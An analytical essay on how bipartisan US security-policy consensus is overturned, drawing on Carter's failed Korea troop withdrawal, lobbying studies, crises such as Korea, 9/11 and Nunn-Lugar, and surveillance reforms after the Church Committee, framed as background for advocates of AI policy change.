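# How Settled Bipartisan Consensus in Security Policy Gets Overturned

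## What a settled security consensus is and what holds it in place

In American politics, a security policy is a settled consensus when the leaders of both parties, the responsible agencies and most recognised experts support it, so that opposing it is politically risky. One example is the stationing of American troops in South Korea. It dates from the Korean War, and every president since has continued it, including Jimmy Carter, who took office in 1977 promising to bring the ground troops home. Other such policies held for decades and then gave way within a few years. Political scientists have long tried to explain why some last and others don't, and the question now has practical importance for people who want Washington to change course on advanced AI.

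Outsiders can check for several signs of a consensus. Votes on the policy are lopsided, the two parties' platforms describe it in similar words, the agencies that carry it out defend it, and the committees that oversee those agencies rarely call a witness who disagrees. Any of these signs can mislead. A defence bill may pass by a huge margin because it also raises soldiers' pay, so a vote on the policy alone is better evidence.

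The penalty for dissent is the most important part of the definition, but it is harder to observe. *Strategic Change in U.S. Foreign Policy* (Chivvis, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, traces it largely to careers. Foreign policy experts move in and out of government and need to stay on good terms with one another to stay employed. Admitting a mistake almost never helps them. Politicians who change their minds risk being accused of flip-flopping. Ordinary voters matter much less. In an April 1975 poll, only 14 percent of respondents supported American involvement if North Korea attacked the South, yet most of Washington still wanted to keep U.S. troops in South Korea.

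To overturn a consensus is to replace the policy's central rule or aim. An adjustment changes the amounts, dates or methods and leaves the rule alone. A lapse happens when a law or treaty runs out because nobody managed to renew it, without anyone having won the argument against it. Korea again gives the contrast. In June 1971 Richard Nixon pulled out 20,000 of the 61,000 troops there, as Dunbar (2019), in *Analyzing Jimmy Carter's failed USFK withdrawal policy*, recounts, to make the South less dependent on American protection. That was a cut of a third, but American ground troops still stood behind the South Korean army, so it counts as an adjustment. Carter wanted no ground troops at all. (He also promised to honour the defence treaty, so one could argue about how central the ground troops were. The line is blurry in practice, and Chivvis and colleagues admit as much about their own cases.)

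### The rules that favour existing policy

Some of the resistance comes from how the United States makes law. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so 41 senators can stop a bill that the majority wants. Overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can always block it. Leaving a treaty is much easier, because presidents have generally done it on their own authority. NATO is an exception, because a 2023 law bars the president from leaving the alliance without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress.

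Export controls, the rules that require a government licence to sell listed goods or technology abroad, leave far more to the president. Congress writes the framework, but the Commerce Department keeps the list and decides on licences for goods with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department does the same for weapons. A president can therefore tighten or relax much of this policy in months, without a vote in Congress.

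Two other devices get around the usual obstacles. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it, so the policy's defenders, rather than its opponents, have to find the votes. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which authorizes surveillance of foreigners abroad, has one. A must-pass bill is one that Congress passes every year, chiefly the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy and has passed for more than six decades running. Members attach measures to it that would never get floor time alone. Either side can use these devices. An NDAA attachment can entrench a policy as easily as change one, and once a new policy is law, the 41 senators who could have blocked it can protect it instead.

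### Monopolies, secrets and reluctant agencies

Most policy never reaches a contested vote, because Congress and the president can deal with only a few issues at a time and leave the rest to groups of specialists who each handle one subject out of public view. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call such a group a policy monopoly when a small set of agencies, committees and experts controls how an issue is defined and decided. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) explain that a monopoly needs institutions with recognised responsibility for the subject and a "policy image", a simple picture of the policy that appeals to widely held values. For years, the image of civilian nuclear power was economic progress in the hands of competent engineers. While such an image holds, outsiders have little reason to interfere, and the specialists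 answer complaints with small concessions that reduce the pressure for change.

The arrangement can also break quickly. When opponents of nuclear power got people to associate it with danger and environmental damage, the monopoly began to collapse. A new image brings in legislators, agencies and courts that had stayed away, and most of them want change. The overlapping jurisdictions that used to protect the policy now give its critics several places to challenge it, and growing attention to the issue attracts still more. Baumgartner and Jones used the term "punctuated equilibrium" for this pattern of long stability with occasional large changes.

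Federal crime policy shows the sequence. In the late 1960s, during riots in many cities, press coverage of crime, public worry about it and congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime bill in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Then the three measures stopped moving together and the subject went back to the specialists, who now had much more money. John Kingdon, another political scientist, called such a moment a policy window, a short period in which a previously blocked change can pass.

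The theory describes the pattern of policy change but cannot predict its date. Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy to a pile of sand that grows grain by grain until it slides. Some slides are tiny and some are enormous, and the last grain looks much like the others. They also point out that getting an issue before Congress and the president is necessary for major change but does not guarantee it. Campaigners can still learn from the theory that the image and the forum are the things to work on.

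Secrecy also helps hold consensus in place in security policy, much more than in nuclear power or crime policy, because the facts that specialists rely on are secret. An outsider who thinks a threat estimate is too high usually can't see the estimate. The effect is clearest when secrets come out. According to Chivvis and colleagues, the 1971 leak of the Pentagon Papers made it easier for Nixon to withdraw from Vietnam. The papers revealed that civilian and military leaders had misled the public about how the war was going, which badly damaged the authority of those in the military who wanted to fight on. In Afghanistan, the Pentagon's reports of progress in training local forces turned out, after years, to be much exaggerated.

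Government agencies also help hold a consensus in place. A president has to delegate, and the people who receive the order know more about the subject than the president does and control what happens next. They may resist because a change threatens their budget or influence, or because it conflicts with their view of the organisation's purpose. Acting slowly is safer than open defiance and works better. The Defense Department repeatedly delayed Donald Trump's orders to leave Syria, and American forces were still there when his first term ended. Barack Obama's promise to close the prison at Guantanamo Bay met similar delays. Agencies can also leak damaging information to the press or brief friendly members of Congress. Chivvis and colleagues are sceptical of talk of a "deep state", because agencies seldom want the same thing and resistance to any one order is patchy. They add that the more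 a White House relies on an agency's expertise to design a change, the more the design reflects that agency's outlook.

Money and jobs hold some policies in place. A base or weapons plant matters a great deal to its district, while the cost of defence spending is spread across the whole country, so a few members of Congress fight hard to keep a programme and almost nobody fights as hard to cut it.

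The last thing that holds a consensus in place is the fear of looking weak, which affects even people who privately agree with the critics. Nixon kept conservative hawks (politicians with a reputation for favouring military strength and distrusting adversaries) behind him during the withdrawal from Vietnam partly by bombing heavily and leaving slowly. When Joe Biden withdrew from Afghanistan in 2021, Republicans in Congress found it harder to attack the withdrawal harshly because Trump had pursued it too.

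### Carter and the troops in South Korea

Carter's attempt failed even though the formal rules hardly stood in his way. The constitution let him decide where to deploy troops, and his party controlled both chambers of Congress. Many major newspapers ran opinion pieces in favour, and a few influential Democratic senators, among them George McGovern and Alan Cranston, shared his worry about another Asian war. The informal supports were the main obstacle.

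Carter had two reasons for wanting American ground troops out of South Korea. After Vietnam, he and many of his advisers feared that the troops could drag the United States into a war over a secondary interest, and that fear grew when North Korean soldiers killed two Americans in the demilitarised zone in the summer of 1976. He had also put human rights at the centre of his foreign policy, and the South's president, Park Chung-hee, who had taken power in a coup in 1961, ran a repressive state. In May 1977 Carter ordered 6,000 troops out by the end of 1978 and the rest of the ground force, about 32,000 in all, by 1982. To compensate, he offered $1.9 billion in military spending and more American aircraft in Korea.

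The monopoly on Korea policy consisted of the Army, the Asia specialists at the State and Defense Departments and the armed services committees. They all saw the troops as a deterrent. No comparable group in the government shared Carter's view of the policy as entanglement with a dictator. The White House expected lawmakers who cared about human rights to speak up for the plan, but few did. When Defense Secretary Harold Brown briefed dozens of members of Congress in July 1977, none spoke in favour of it.

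The Army was the first to act against the withdrawal. In March 1977, before Carter issued the order, officers in Korea began work on an informal plan to oppose it and cultivated members of Congress and the intelligence agencies. General John Vessey, who commanded the American forces there, later said that his staff told visiting members of Congress nothing dishonest, but "we certainly didn't tell them that president Carter's plan was a good idea." His chief of staff, General John Singlaub, told a reporter in May that the plan would lead to war, and Carter removed him. Singlaub then repeated his objections to a House subcommittee whose chairman, the Democrat Samuel Stratton, also opposed the plan. In August the Army's chief of staff testified that nobody had consulted the Joint Chiefs on whether to withdraw at all. The chiefs had accepted a slow withdrawal in return for more spending, but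 they repeatedly pointed out that the president had offered no military reason for withdrawing.

Carter's own appointees also worked against the plan. Richard Holbrooke, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, defended it in public in May 1977, but that summer he met almost weekly with Michael Armacost of the National Security Council staff, Morton Abramowitz of the Defense Department and others to discuss ways to stop it. They first tried to change Carter's mind, then to delay and weaken the plan. Holbrooke later called their effort "a full-scale rebellion against the President."

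It is less clear whether they leaked. Stratton's subcommittee went to the press repeatedly, and Singlaub's remarks were on the record. But a 1982 case study by Robert Rich, who worked on the government's Korea desk, describes officials reversing a perfectly clear policy through a closed consensus among themselves, without leaks designed to embarrass the president. Both accounts may be right, with Congress and the generals objecting publicly while the diplomats worked quietly. Rich's explanation, quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Ground Force Withdrawal From Korea*, is that in such cases motives mix and each group holds on to its own preferred goal.

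By April 1978 the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was telling Carter that everyone was against him, even Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. Carter gave ground in his public statement, *Withdrawal of U.S. Ground Combat Forces From the Republic of Korea*, which cut the first stage to one combat battalion and 2,600 noncombat personnel by the end of the year. He also urged Congress to approve $275 million in military credits for Seoul and the transfer of $800 million in equipment. So Congress did have formal power over the plan, through its vote on the aid meant to make the withdrawal safe.

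New intelligence finally ended Carter's plan to withdraw US troops from South Korea. In 1977 the Defense Intelligence Agency reported a new North Korean tank division, and the Army command in Seoul then asked for a full study. The analyst John Armstrong produced much larger estimates of the North's strength. Accounts differ on the size of the increase. The Diplomat's *How the 'Deep State' Stopped a US President From Withdrawing US Troops* (2018) puts the tank force at 80 percent larger than analysts had thought, while an opinion article in The Hill puts tanks and artillery at up to 35 percent larger and the army at up to a third larger. The National Security Archive (2017), a research group that publishes declassified records, describes senior officials and officers in Seoul seizing on the new numbers. Carter doubted them, but a president has few other sources for a secret estimate. The estimate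 may have been right, but people who already opposed the plan had asked for the study, received it first and knew how to use it.

Commercial interests played little visible part. Troops abroad don't support a factory in anyone's district, and those with the most at stake were the Army, which stood to lose a mission, and the governments in Seoul and Tokyo. Japan's prime minister pressed Vice President Walter Mondale to get the decision changed as early as February 1977, and Park lectured Carter about it in person in June 1979. Fear of looking weak did more to hold the consensus in place. John Glenn, a Democratic senator and decorated Korean War pilot, published a report on why the troops were essential, and the Republican Charles Percy promised the administration united opposition from his party. The senators who agreed with Carter had little desire to fight the two of them.

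In January 1979 aides persuaded Carter to order a review of troop levels. That summer he suspended the withdrawal, and in 1981 Ronald Reagan formally reversed the policy. Chivvis and colleagues think a president who built support before giving orders and listened to his advisers' worries might have done better. They may be right, but Nixon's successful cut six years earlier isn't good evidence that better management would have saved Carter's larger plan. Nixon asked for less, and Congress was itself pushing for reductions at the time.

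### How often policy changes

One failure doesn't show how common failure is. The best figures come from a study of lobbying, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009). Nobody has a list of everything that people in Washington are trying to change, and the cases that come to mind are the famous ones. The team therefore drew a random sample of organisations from the disclosure reports that lobbying organisations must file, weighted towards the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each about the most recent issue they had worked on. When respondents wanted to discuss a more interesting issue, the interviewers brought them back to the most recent one. This gave 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from trade with China to hearing tests for newborns, and the team followed each for about four years.

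Almost seven in ten of the 98 issues had seen no policy change after two years, and six in ten had seen none after four. Where policy did change, significant changes outnumbered modest ones by more than two to one by the fourth year, which fits punctuated equilibrium better than the idea that policy changes in small steps. Lobbying continued for at least six years on 62 of the issues.

Resources explained surprisingly little about the outcomes, mainly because a well-funded campaign tends to provoke a well-funded opposition. Only 19 issues had badly lopsided resources. The richer side wanted change in twelve of them and got some change in five of those twelve. In the other seven, the richer side defended the existing policy, which survived six times.

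The president mattered much more. In the team's statistical model, an existing policy had an 88 percent chance of surviving two years when the administration was not pushing for change and a 29 percent chance when it was. When the administration defended the existing policy, the chance of change fell from 24 percent to 6 percent. The administration actively sought change on twelve of the 98 issues, and eight of those twelve changed significantly within four years, so Carter's defeat looks unusual by comparison.

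The rate of change for a settled security consensus is probably a good deal lower than four in ten. Most of the 98 issues were domestic, and the security items were things like export controls on fast computers, the Cuba embargo and the purchase of particular military aircraft. Most of the 98 also already had organised groups on both sides, whereas a settled consensus by definition has few people willing to argue against it. But the short study period lowers the four-in-ten figure by missing later changes. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that change had become more common between the second year and the fourth, and that a longer study might have found that more than half of the issues changed. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues have since revisited the same 98 issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to ask whether the winners are still the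 winners.

### Why the failures matter

Chivvis and colleagues worked on a much larger scale of change and with far fewer cases. They considered thirty attempts at strategic change since 1900 and examined five, all after the Second World War: the military build-up that Harry Truman adopted in 1950, Nixon's withdrawal from Vietnam, Carter's attempt in Korea, the enlargement of NATO under Bill Clinton, and George W. Bush's war on terror after 9/11. Five factors stood out:

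- a major external crisis
- a concerted White House effort to overcome resistance in the agencies
- a president willing to spend political capital on the change
- a united executive and Congress
- an approach that deals with the psychological obstacles to change

In practice, the fifth means presenting the change as a way to avoid losses, because people defend what they have already invested in and react more strongly to a threatened loss than to a promised gain. According to the study, not all five are necessary. No crisis drove NATO enlargement or the 2021 exit from Afghanistan. The study also warns that crises usually push the United States to do more abroad and rarely help anyone who wants it to do less.

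These factors are plausible, and real episodes support each one, but four of the five cases succeeded, which limits what the comparison can establish. Suppose that reformers make a hundred attempts to overturn a consensus, eighty of them after a crisis, and that ten attempts succeed, eight of them after a crisis. One in ten succeeds with or without a crisis, so the crisis makes no difference. Someone who studies only the ten successes, however, will see that eight followed a crisis and conclude that a crisis makes success more likely. Baumgartner and colleagues make the same complaint about research on lobbying, which they think relies on captivating examples that are not typical.

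Choosing cases by their success also makes the winners' tactics look better than they were, because it leaves out people who tried the same tactics and lost. It also hides changes that passed and were later reversed, which look like successes if the story stops early enough. An account of how consensus breaks should therefore also include failures and reversals, even when there are too few of either to calculate proper odds. Carter's case already weakens the list of five. His party held the White House, the House and the Senate, but too few of its members were willing to defend the plan for the government to be united behind it.

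## Why some crises open a policy and others harden it

Carter had no recent crisis to build support for his plan. The shock of Vietnam had largely faded by 1977, and Chivvis and colleagues think this contributed to the plan's failure. But a crisis can also strengthen the policy it seems to discredit, so campaigners who wait for a disaster to win support are taking a risk.

### How a shock becomes a law

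A crisis changes policy in several steps. First, a sudden harm makes the president and Congress look at a subject they had left to a policy monopoly. Next, the harm discredits an assumption. People usually fit new facts into beliefs they already hold, but a bad enough surprise makes that hard. Officials then face pressure to act, because doing nothing after a disaster looks like negligence, even when it is the best choice. Finally, they adopt a proposal, usually one already drafted, often for other reasons, because they have little time to write their own. Its supporters can say that the harm would have been prevented or easier to handle if the government had listened to them earlier.

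The process can stall at any step, but the second step mostly determines its direction, because people rarely agree on which assumption has failed. After a surprise attack, people can use the same facts to conclude either that the intelligence agencies had too little power or that they used their power poorly.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls such shocks focusing events, meaning sudden, visible harms that draw public and official attention to a problem. His *After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out which lead to new policy. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil on the Alaskan coast in 1989, legislation on cleaning up oil spills had been stuck in Congress for fourteen years. Public anger at the damage ended the deadlock. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had less concrete results.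 Its effects were hard to see, and the two sides in the fight over nuclear power already held fixed positions.

According to Birkland's lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, the attention a disaster gets depends on media coverage, the damage and deaths, the area affected, how many groups speak up, and whether the people discussing existing policy are for or against it. The last factor mattered more for earthquakes than for hurricanes, which Birkland attributes to earthquake policy involving more politics. According to Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, some interest groups try to widen the issue after a disaster and others try to contain it. For example, an oil company would rather discuss one captain's mistakes than the design of tankers.

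Birkland's disasters differ from security crises in one important way: they have no enemy. Nobody worries that a mild response to a hurricane will encourage the next one. After an attack, people do worry about that, and politicians who fear looking weak have a strong reason to choose the tougher response. (Birkland's later book, *Lessons of Disaster*, does treat September 11 as a focusing event.)

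### NSC-68 and the Korean War

At the start of 1950 both parties agreed that defence should be cheap. Harry Truman had committed to keeping the Pentagon's budget below $15 billion a year, Congress supported him, and military spending was about 5 percent of national output. Paul Nitze, the new head of policy planning at the State Department, thought this was dangerous. He and a small group of like-minded officials from State and the Pentagon wrote NSC-68, a paper that proposed a large build-up of conventional and nuclear forces. It also called for the United States to resist communism everywhere, not just in the few vital regions that earlier strategy had concentrated on. On the advice of Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, Nitze left the cost out of the paper.

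By then, the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, years before most Americans expected it, and the Communists had won the civil war in China. These shocks led to NSC-68 but did not get it adopted. Defense Secretary Louis Johnson called the project "a conspiracy". Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, feared that heavy spending would damage American industry. George Kennan, Nitze's predecessor and the original theorist of containment, thought the Soviet bomb had been predictable and changed little, and the CIA doubted that Moscow would become as aggressive as Nitze expected. Truman shelved the paper because it had no cost estimates, and it seemed likely to be discarded, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*.

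North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and American officials took the invasion as the start of a Soviet offensive. It fitted NSC-68 well because it happened in Asia, where Nitze had warned of Communist advances, and American nuclear weapons had not deterred it. Congress added $35.3 billion to a defence budget of $13.3 billion with little dissent. In September Truman approved NSC-68 and fired Johnson. From 1952 to 1954 the military took about 15 percent of national output. Eisenhower later cut spending, but it never returned to the level of the late 1940s. The political scientist Robert Jervis, quoted by Chivvis and colleagues, thought that much of the resistance collapsed once the budget had exceeded its ceiling and the economy had not fallen apart.

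The Korean War came at a good moment for Nitze and other supporters of NSC-68. Acheson and other officials had already made their case about the Soviet threat in public speeches. Some of the paper's strongest opponents, including Kennan, had left their posts. Nitze also insisted that NSC-68 was consistent with existing doctrine, a doubtful claim that made the paper easier to accept. He was partly right, because the war overturned the consensus on low defence spending but made the consensus on containment stronger and much broader.

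### September 11 and the Patriot Act

The response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, was even faster. George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act on October 26, about six weeks later. The Senate had passed it 98 to 1, with only Russ Feingold, a Wisconsin Democrat, voting against it. The act made it easier for the government to wiretap suspects, search property and obtain business records, and for intelligence officers and criminal investigators to share information.

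Many of the surveillance powers Congress granted after the 2001 attacks had been proposed years earlier. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Clinton administration asked for broader powers to tap a suspect's calls from phone to phone, and Congress refused. So a terrorist attack does not guarantee new surveillance powers, even when officials have a proposal ready. The 2001 attacks killed far more people, came from abroad and left many Americans expecting another.

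Legislators are also at their weakest in the first weeks of a crisis. The White House has more information than they do, and many members hold back criticism for fear of seeming unpatriotic. Chivvis and colleagues observe that Congress tends to grow bolder later, once it has held hearings and can judge the results. The Patriot Act was almost three years old when the 9/11 Commission reported in July 2004 that the agencies had failed to share and connect what they knew. Some of the act's powers had expiry dates, but Congress did not substantially cut back its surveillance provisions until after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013.

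The foreign policy that followed the attacks had an even longer history. In 1992, two Defense Department officials, Paul Wolfowitz and Lewis Libby, wrote a planning document arguing that the United States should prevent any new rival from emerging and act alone when necessary. The government dropped it after it was leaked and caused a public controversy. Both men were back in office in 2001. The administration then adopted a strategy much like theirs and used it to justify invading Iraq, whose ruler, Saddam Hussein, had no link to al-Qaeda. It could have fought a narrower war against al-Qaeda alone or put most of its effort into defence at home. Public opinion was not an obstacle to the wider war. Weeks after the attacks, 71 percent of Americans favoured fighting other terrorist groups and the countries that helped them, as well as the attackers.

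### Paying to dismantle Soviet weapons

In the autumn of 1991, a crisis led Congress to cooperate with an adversary, on the second attempt. Soon after Soviet hardliners failed to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev that August, Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, visited Gorbachev in Moscow and came home worried about who would control the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Les Aspin, Nunn's counterpart in the House, had separately proposed $1 billion in humanitarian aid. They combined the two ideas in an amendment to the annual defence bill that covered food and medicine, the transport and dismantling of weapons, environmental clean-up and housing for decommissioned Soviet officers.

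Nunn and Aspin withdrew the amendment. The economy was weak, voters disliked foreign aid, and the White House gave little support. Some senators told Nunn they would not vote for the bill because they could not explain it in a one-minute sound bite.

About a week later, the Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet 'Loose Nukes'* reported a second attempt, led by Richard Lugar, a Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, with a group of fifteen senators from both parties. They asked for up to $500 million instead of $1 billion, all from the defence budget and only for dismantling weapons and the Soviet military. They dropped the flights of food and medicine and called the proposal a "national security issue, not a foreign aid issue". On the same day, a Harvard team released *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, the result of six months' work. Ashton Carter, a co-author who later became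 defence secretary, said the Soviets would need seven years to dismantle 15,000 weapons without help. Those weapons were in four republics that were heading for independence.

Ashton Carter had briefed Nunn and Lugar, and then a larger group of senators, several of whom switched sides. He also helped the two senators' staff with the bill. In the Senate debate, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online, Robert Byrd supported it as a way to keep the weapons from terrorists and black-market buyers. Lugar later told the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that the bill passed by a large majority in the Senate and on a voice vote in the House. The Soviet Union dissolved in December. By 2009 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,500 nuclear warheads, 768 intercontinental missiles and 32 nuclear submarines.

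Private foundations had paid for the study, so the historian Benjamin Soskis examined how much credit it deserves for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013), Soskis notes that people who credit the study point to the timing: Congress rejected the idea before senators heard the briefing and accepted it afterward. But several other things changed in those weeks. Nunn gained a Republican partner, and the bill became smaller and simpler and lost the food aid. Soviet officials also came to Washington to ask for help, and a 2010 dissertation by Sara Kutchesfahani, which Soskis cites, gives them most of the credit for the sense of urgency. Nunn had been worried before anyone briefed him. Soskis concludes that a similar law might have passed without the study, though almost certainly later. That seems right, and a delay could have been dangerous.

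The White House was hardly involved, and a spokesman said it needed no extra money or authority for the Soviets that year. Baumgartner and colleagues found that most policies survive when the administration isn't pushing for change, so the senators' success was unusual. They also had no disaster to point to, such as a missing bomb, so the study had to make a possible harm vivid enough to have the same effect as a real one.

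### Krebs and the Cuban missile crisis

Krebs (2015), in *How Dominant Narratives Rise and Fall*, checked the standard history of the Cold War consensus against a large set of newspaper editorials and found both its start and end dates wrong. In that history, Americans agreed on fighting communism from the late 1940s until the agreement broke down in the late 1960s because of Vietnam. This account fits the usual theory that ideas persist until a large, unexpected failure discredits them.

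Krebs, a political scientist at the University of Minnesota, chose two newspapers with opposed politics, the liberal New York Times and the conservative Chicago Tribune. Student assistants collected their editorials on foreign affairs from every fifth day between 1945 and 1991, or every third day in years when that produced too few, for a total of nearly 9,100. Readers, most of them doctoral students in political science, then filled in a 14-point questionnaire on each editorial. The questions covered, for example, whether the editorial described the communist powers as aggressive or peaceful, whether it treated them as one bloc, and whether Americans should care if another country went communist. If the answers for both papers matched year after year, Krebs could say the papers shared a narrative, a common story about the world that sets the terms of debate.

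The shared story was narrower than historians had thought. It covered the nature of the communist enemy and the idea that a loss in one place would lead to losses elsewhere. The two newspapers came to share it only in the 1950s, during and after a frustrating war in Korea. It began to erode in the early 1960s, before Lyndon Johnson sent large numbers of troops to Vietnam in 1965.

In *Tracing the Cold War consensus*, Krebs (2015) argues that failure leads people to debate within the existing narrative. During the Korean War, conservative Republicans could have said that Korea was not worth American lives, but most blamed Truman for leaving East Asia exposed, implying that containment had not been global enough. That left the view that the United States should do less abroad without its natural leaders. Mainstream critics of the Vietnam War said that its losses outweighed its benefits or that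 it misapplied containment, but they did not challenge containment itself.

On this account, success in a crisis makes a new story possible. The missile crisis of October 1962 ended with the Soviet Union removing its missiles from Cuba, and most Americans saw it as a triumph for John F. Kennedy. A president who has just faced down Moscow can talk about peace without looking weak. In June 1963 Kennedy gave a speech asking Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union, and that summer the two countries agreed to ban all but underground nuclear tests. But according to *Preponderance Lost*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, Nitze came away from the crisis believing as firmly as ever that American weakness invites attack.

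The editorial data have some weaknesses. A second reader checked only the first twenty editorials from each paper each year. The two readers agreed 78 percent of the time, and their average Cohen's kappa was 0.49, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Krebs reports that statisticians would call this moderate. Where the readers disagreed, Krebs kept the answer of the main one, who had usually read a whole year of one paper, so some of the change from one year to the next could come from a change of reader. That would matter less for a shift that lasts several years, which is what Krebs describes.

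The larger problem is that Krebs's finding, drawn from editorials, concerns what respectable people could say in public, not what the government did. If the Cold War story was already weakening by 1963, that did not stop the government from increasing the American force in Vietnam from about 16,000 that year to more than 500,000 five years later. A shift in what people can say is often necessary for changing a policy, but it does not change the policy by itself.

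### Why restraint seldom wins

Chivvis and colleagues mostly agree with Krebs about the Korean War, although their general views seem to conflict. In their Carnegie study, Chivvis and colleagues argue that crises bring change, though rarely restraint, while Krebs finds that failures protect the existing story. On Korea, Chivvis and colleagues explain the rise in the defence budget, and Krebs explains why the war strengthened the belief in a global communist threat.

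The Carnegie study treats Nixon's withdrawal from Vietnam as a reversal of NSC-68's strategy, and as its only example of a successful attempt to do less. Krebs's evidence suggests that the reversal was partial. Long failure ended the commitment to Vietnam, but Nixon wanted to leave in order to compete better with the Soviet Union, and his critics in both parties still accepted that the competition was necessary. The reversal was also slow. Congress began cutting off money for operations in neighbouring countries in December 1969, nearly two years after the Tet Offensive, the North Vietnamese attack that persuaded Johnson that he could not win at an acceptable cost, and American troops stayed until 1973.

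Nunn-Lugar fits both accounts better than it first appears to. It was a new programme with new spending, so it satisfied the urge to do something. It came just as the United States was winning the Cold War, when helping Moscow was less likely to look soft than ten years earlier. One case can't establish either point, but it suggests that cooperation has a better chance when its supporters can present it as a programme and their side feels secure.

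The first group to explain an event has a large advantage in deciding what follows from it. In security policy that is usually the executive branch, because it holds the classified information, and officials rarely blame a disaster on their agencies having too much power. Outsiders can compete when they know something the government has not made public or pieced together. For example, Ashton Carter's team could tell senators where the Soviet weapons were and how long dismantling them would take.

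Having a proposal ready matters too, but the losing side often has one as well. Kennan believed that the United States could contain the Soviet Union within Truman's budget, and in 2001 many experts favoured a limited campaign against al-Qaeda. Both ideas required politicians to tell frightened voters that the event had changed less than it seemed. Nitze, Wolfowitz and Libby offered a large response and had jobs from which they could push it. Nunn and Lugar, who wanted something closer to Kennan's prudence, had a bill with a price, a list of tasks and a deadline. The AI incidents of 2026 can likewise be explained in more than one way, and people who want restraint will need a proposal that politicians can act on at once.

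## How exposure of secret surveillance led to new limits

Secrecy lets intelligence agencies give the first explanation of an attack, but when somebody publishes their secrets, they have to answer for them. Twice since the 1970s, such exposure has led Congress to limit surveillance that presidents of both parties had permitted for years. Both episodes involved a leak, an official inquiry that confirmed what was leaked, a court ruling against the government and a law that the agencies could accept, though not in the same order. Leaks in 2005 and 2006, however, ended with a law that widened the agencies' powers.

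### Wiretaps without a judge

From the 1940s, presidents approved wiretaps in the name of national security without asking a court, and Congress let them. A 1968 law required court orders for wiretaps in criminal investigations, but one clause left the president's constitutional powers over national security intact and undefined. Senators discussed that clause on the floor only once. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Electronic Surveillance Within the United States for Foreign Intelligence Purposes* (1976), Senator Edward Kennedy described the five sets of hearings that followed in five years and the bills that died in committee.

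The issue reached the U.S. Supreme Court through a criminal case. The Nixon administration charged three people with conspiring to destroy government property and accused one of them of bombing a CIA office in Michigan. The administration admitted that agents had overheard this defendant on a wiretap that no judge had approved. In *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), usually called the Keith ruling after the trial judge, all eight justices who took part ruled against the government.

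The government had argued that judges knew too little about security threats and that telling them about wiretaps would cause leaks. Justice Lewis Powell answered that judges handle difficult questions all the time, and that if senior officials could not explain a threat to a court, they might not have good enough grounds for the wiretap. But the ruling covered only domestic groups and left open what the president could do about foreign powers and their agents. Powell also suggested that Congress could set looser standards for security cases and send wiretap requests to a specially designated court.

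The ruling had some effect before the public knew about the surveillance it was stopping. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had been passing the FBI and the Secret Service messages involving people on a watch list. According to the National Security Archive's *Wiretap Debate Déjà Vu* (2006), the list included the singer Joan Baez, the actress Jane Fonda and the paediatrician Benjamin Spock. In October 1973 Attorney General Elliot Richardson found out and asked the NSA to stop while he considered what the ruling meant.

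The courts could not do much more alone. People usually learned of a wiretap only if the government prosecuted them, so most targets never had a chance to object.

### Hersh's story and the Church Committee

On December 22, 1974, the New York Times published *Huge C.I.A. Operation Reported in U.S. Against Antiwar Forces* (Hersh, 1974), which reported that the CIA had violated its charter by spying on the antiwar movement and that a special unit kept files on at least 10,000 Americans. Congress was ready to believe it. The Watergate inquiry had already found that the White House used intelligence agencies against domestic opponents, Nixon had resigned in August, and the Democrats had made large gains in November. Five weeks after the story, the Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate.

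Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho, chaired the committee. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*, the leaders of both parties picked members with a range of political views, and the majority leader warned against a "television extravaganza". The committee held most of its hearings in private and used the public ones for a few well-documented cases. Ford promised to cooperate. The staff, 150 people at its peak, started from the agencies' own records of misconduct, including a CIA file known as the "Family Jewels". In 16 months they interviewed about 800 witnesses and reviewed 110,000 documents.

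The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) corrected Hersh's number and described more extensive abuses. The CIA unit had separate files on about 7,200 Americans, but its computer index held some 300,000 names. Over twenty years the CIA had also opened nearly a quarter of a million letters. Under SHAMROCK, telegraph companies had been giving the NSA copies of international cables since 1945. The FBI had run a long campaign, COINTELPRO, to disrupt and discredit groups it thought dangerous, and its targets included Martin Luther King.

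The committee traced these abuses back to Franklin Roosevelt's administration and blamed no single party or president, which made its findings easier to accept. John Tower, the committee's Republican vice-chairman, warned against tying the president's hands but agreed that there had been "intelligence excesses" and that Congress needed to pass new laws.

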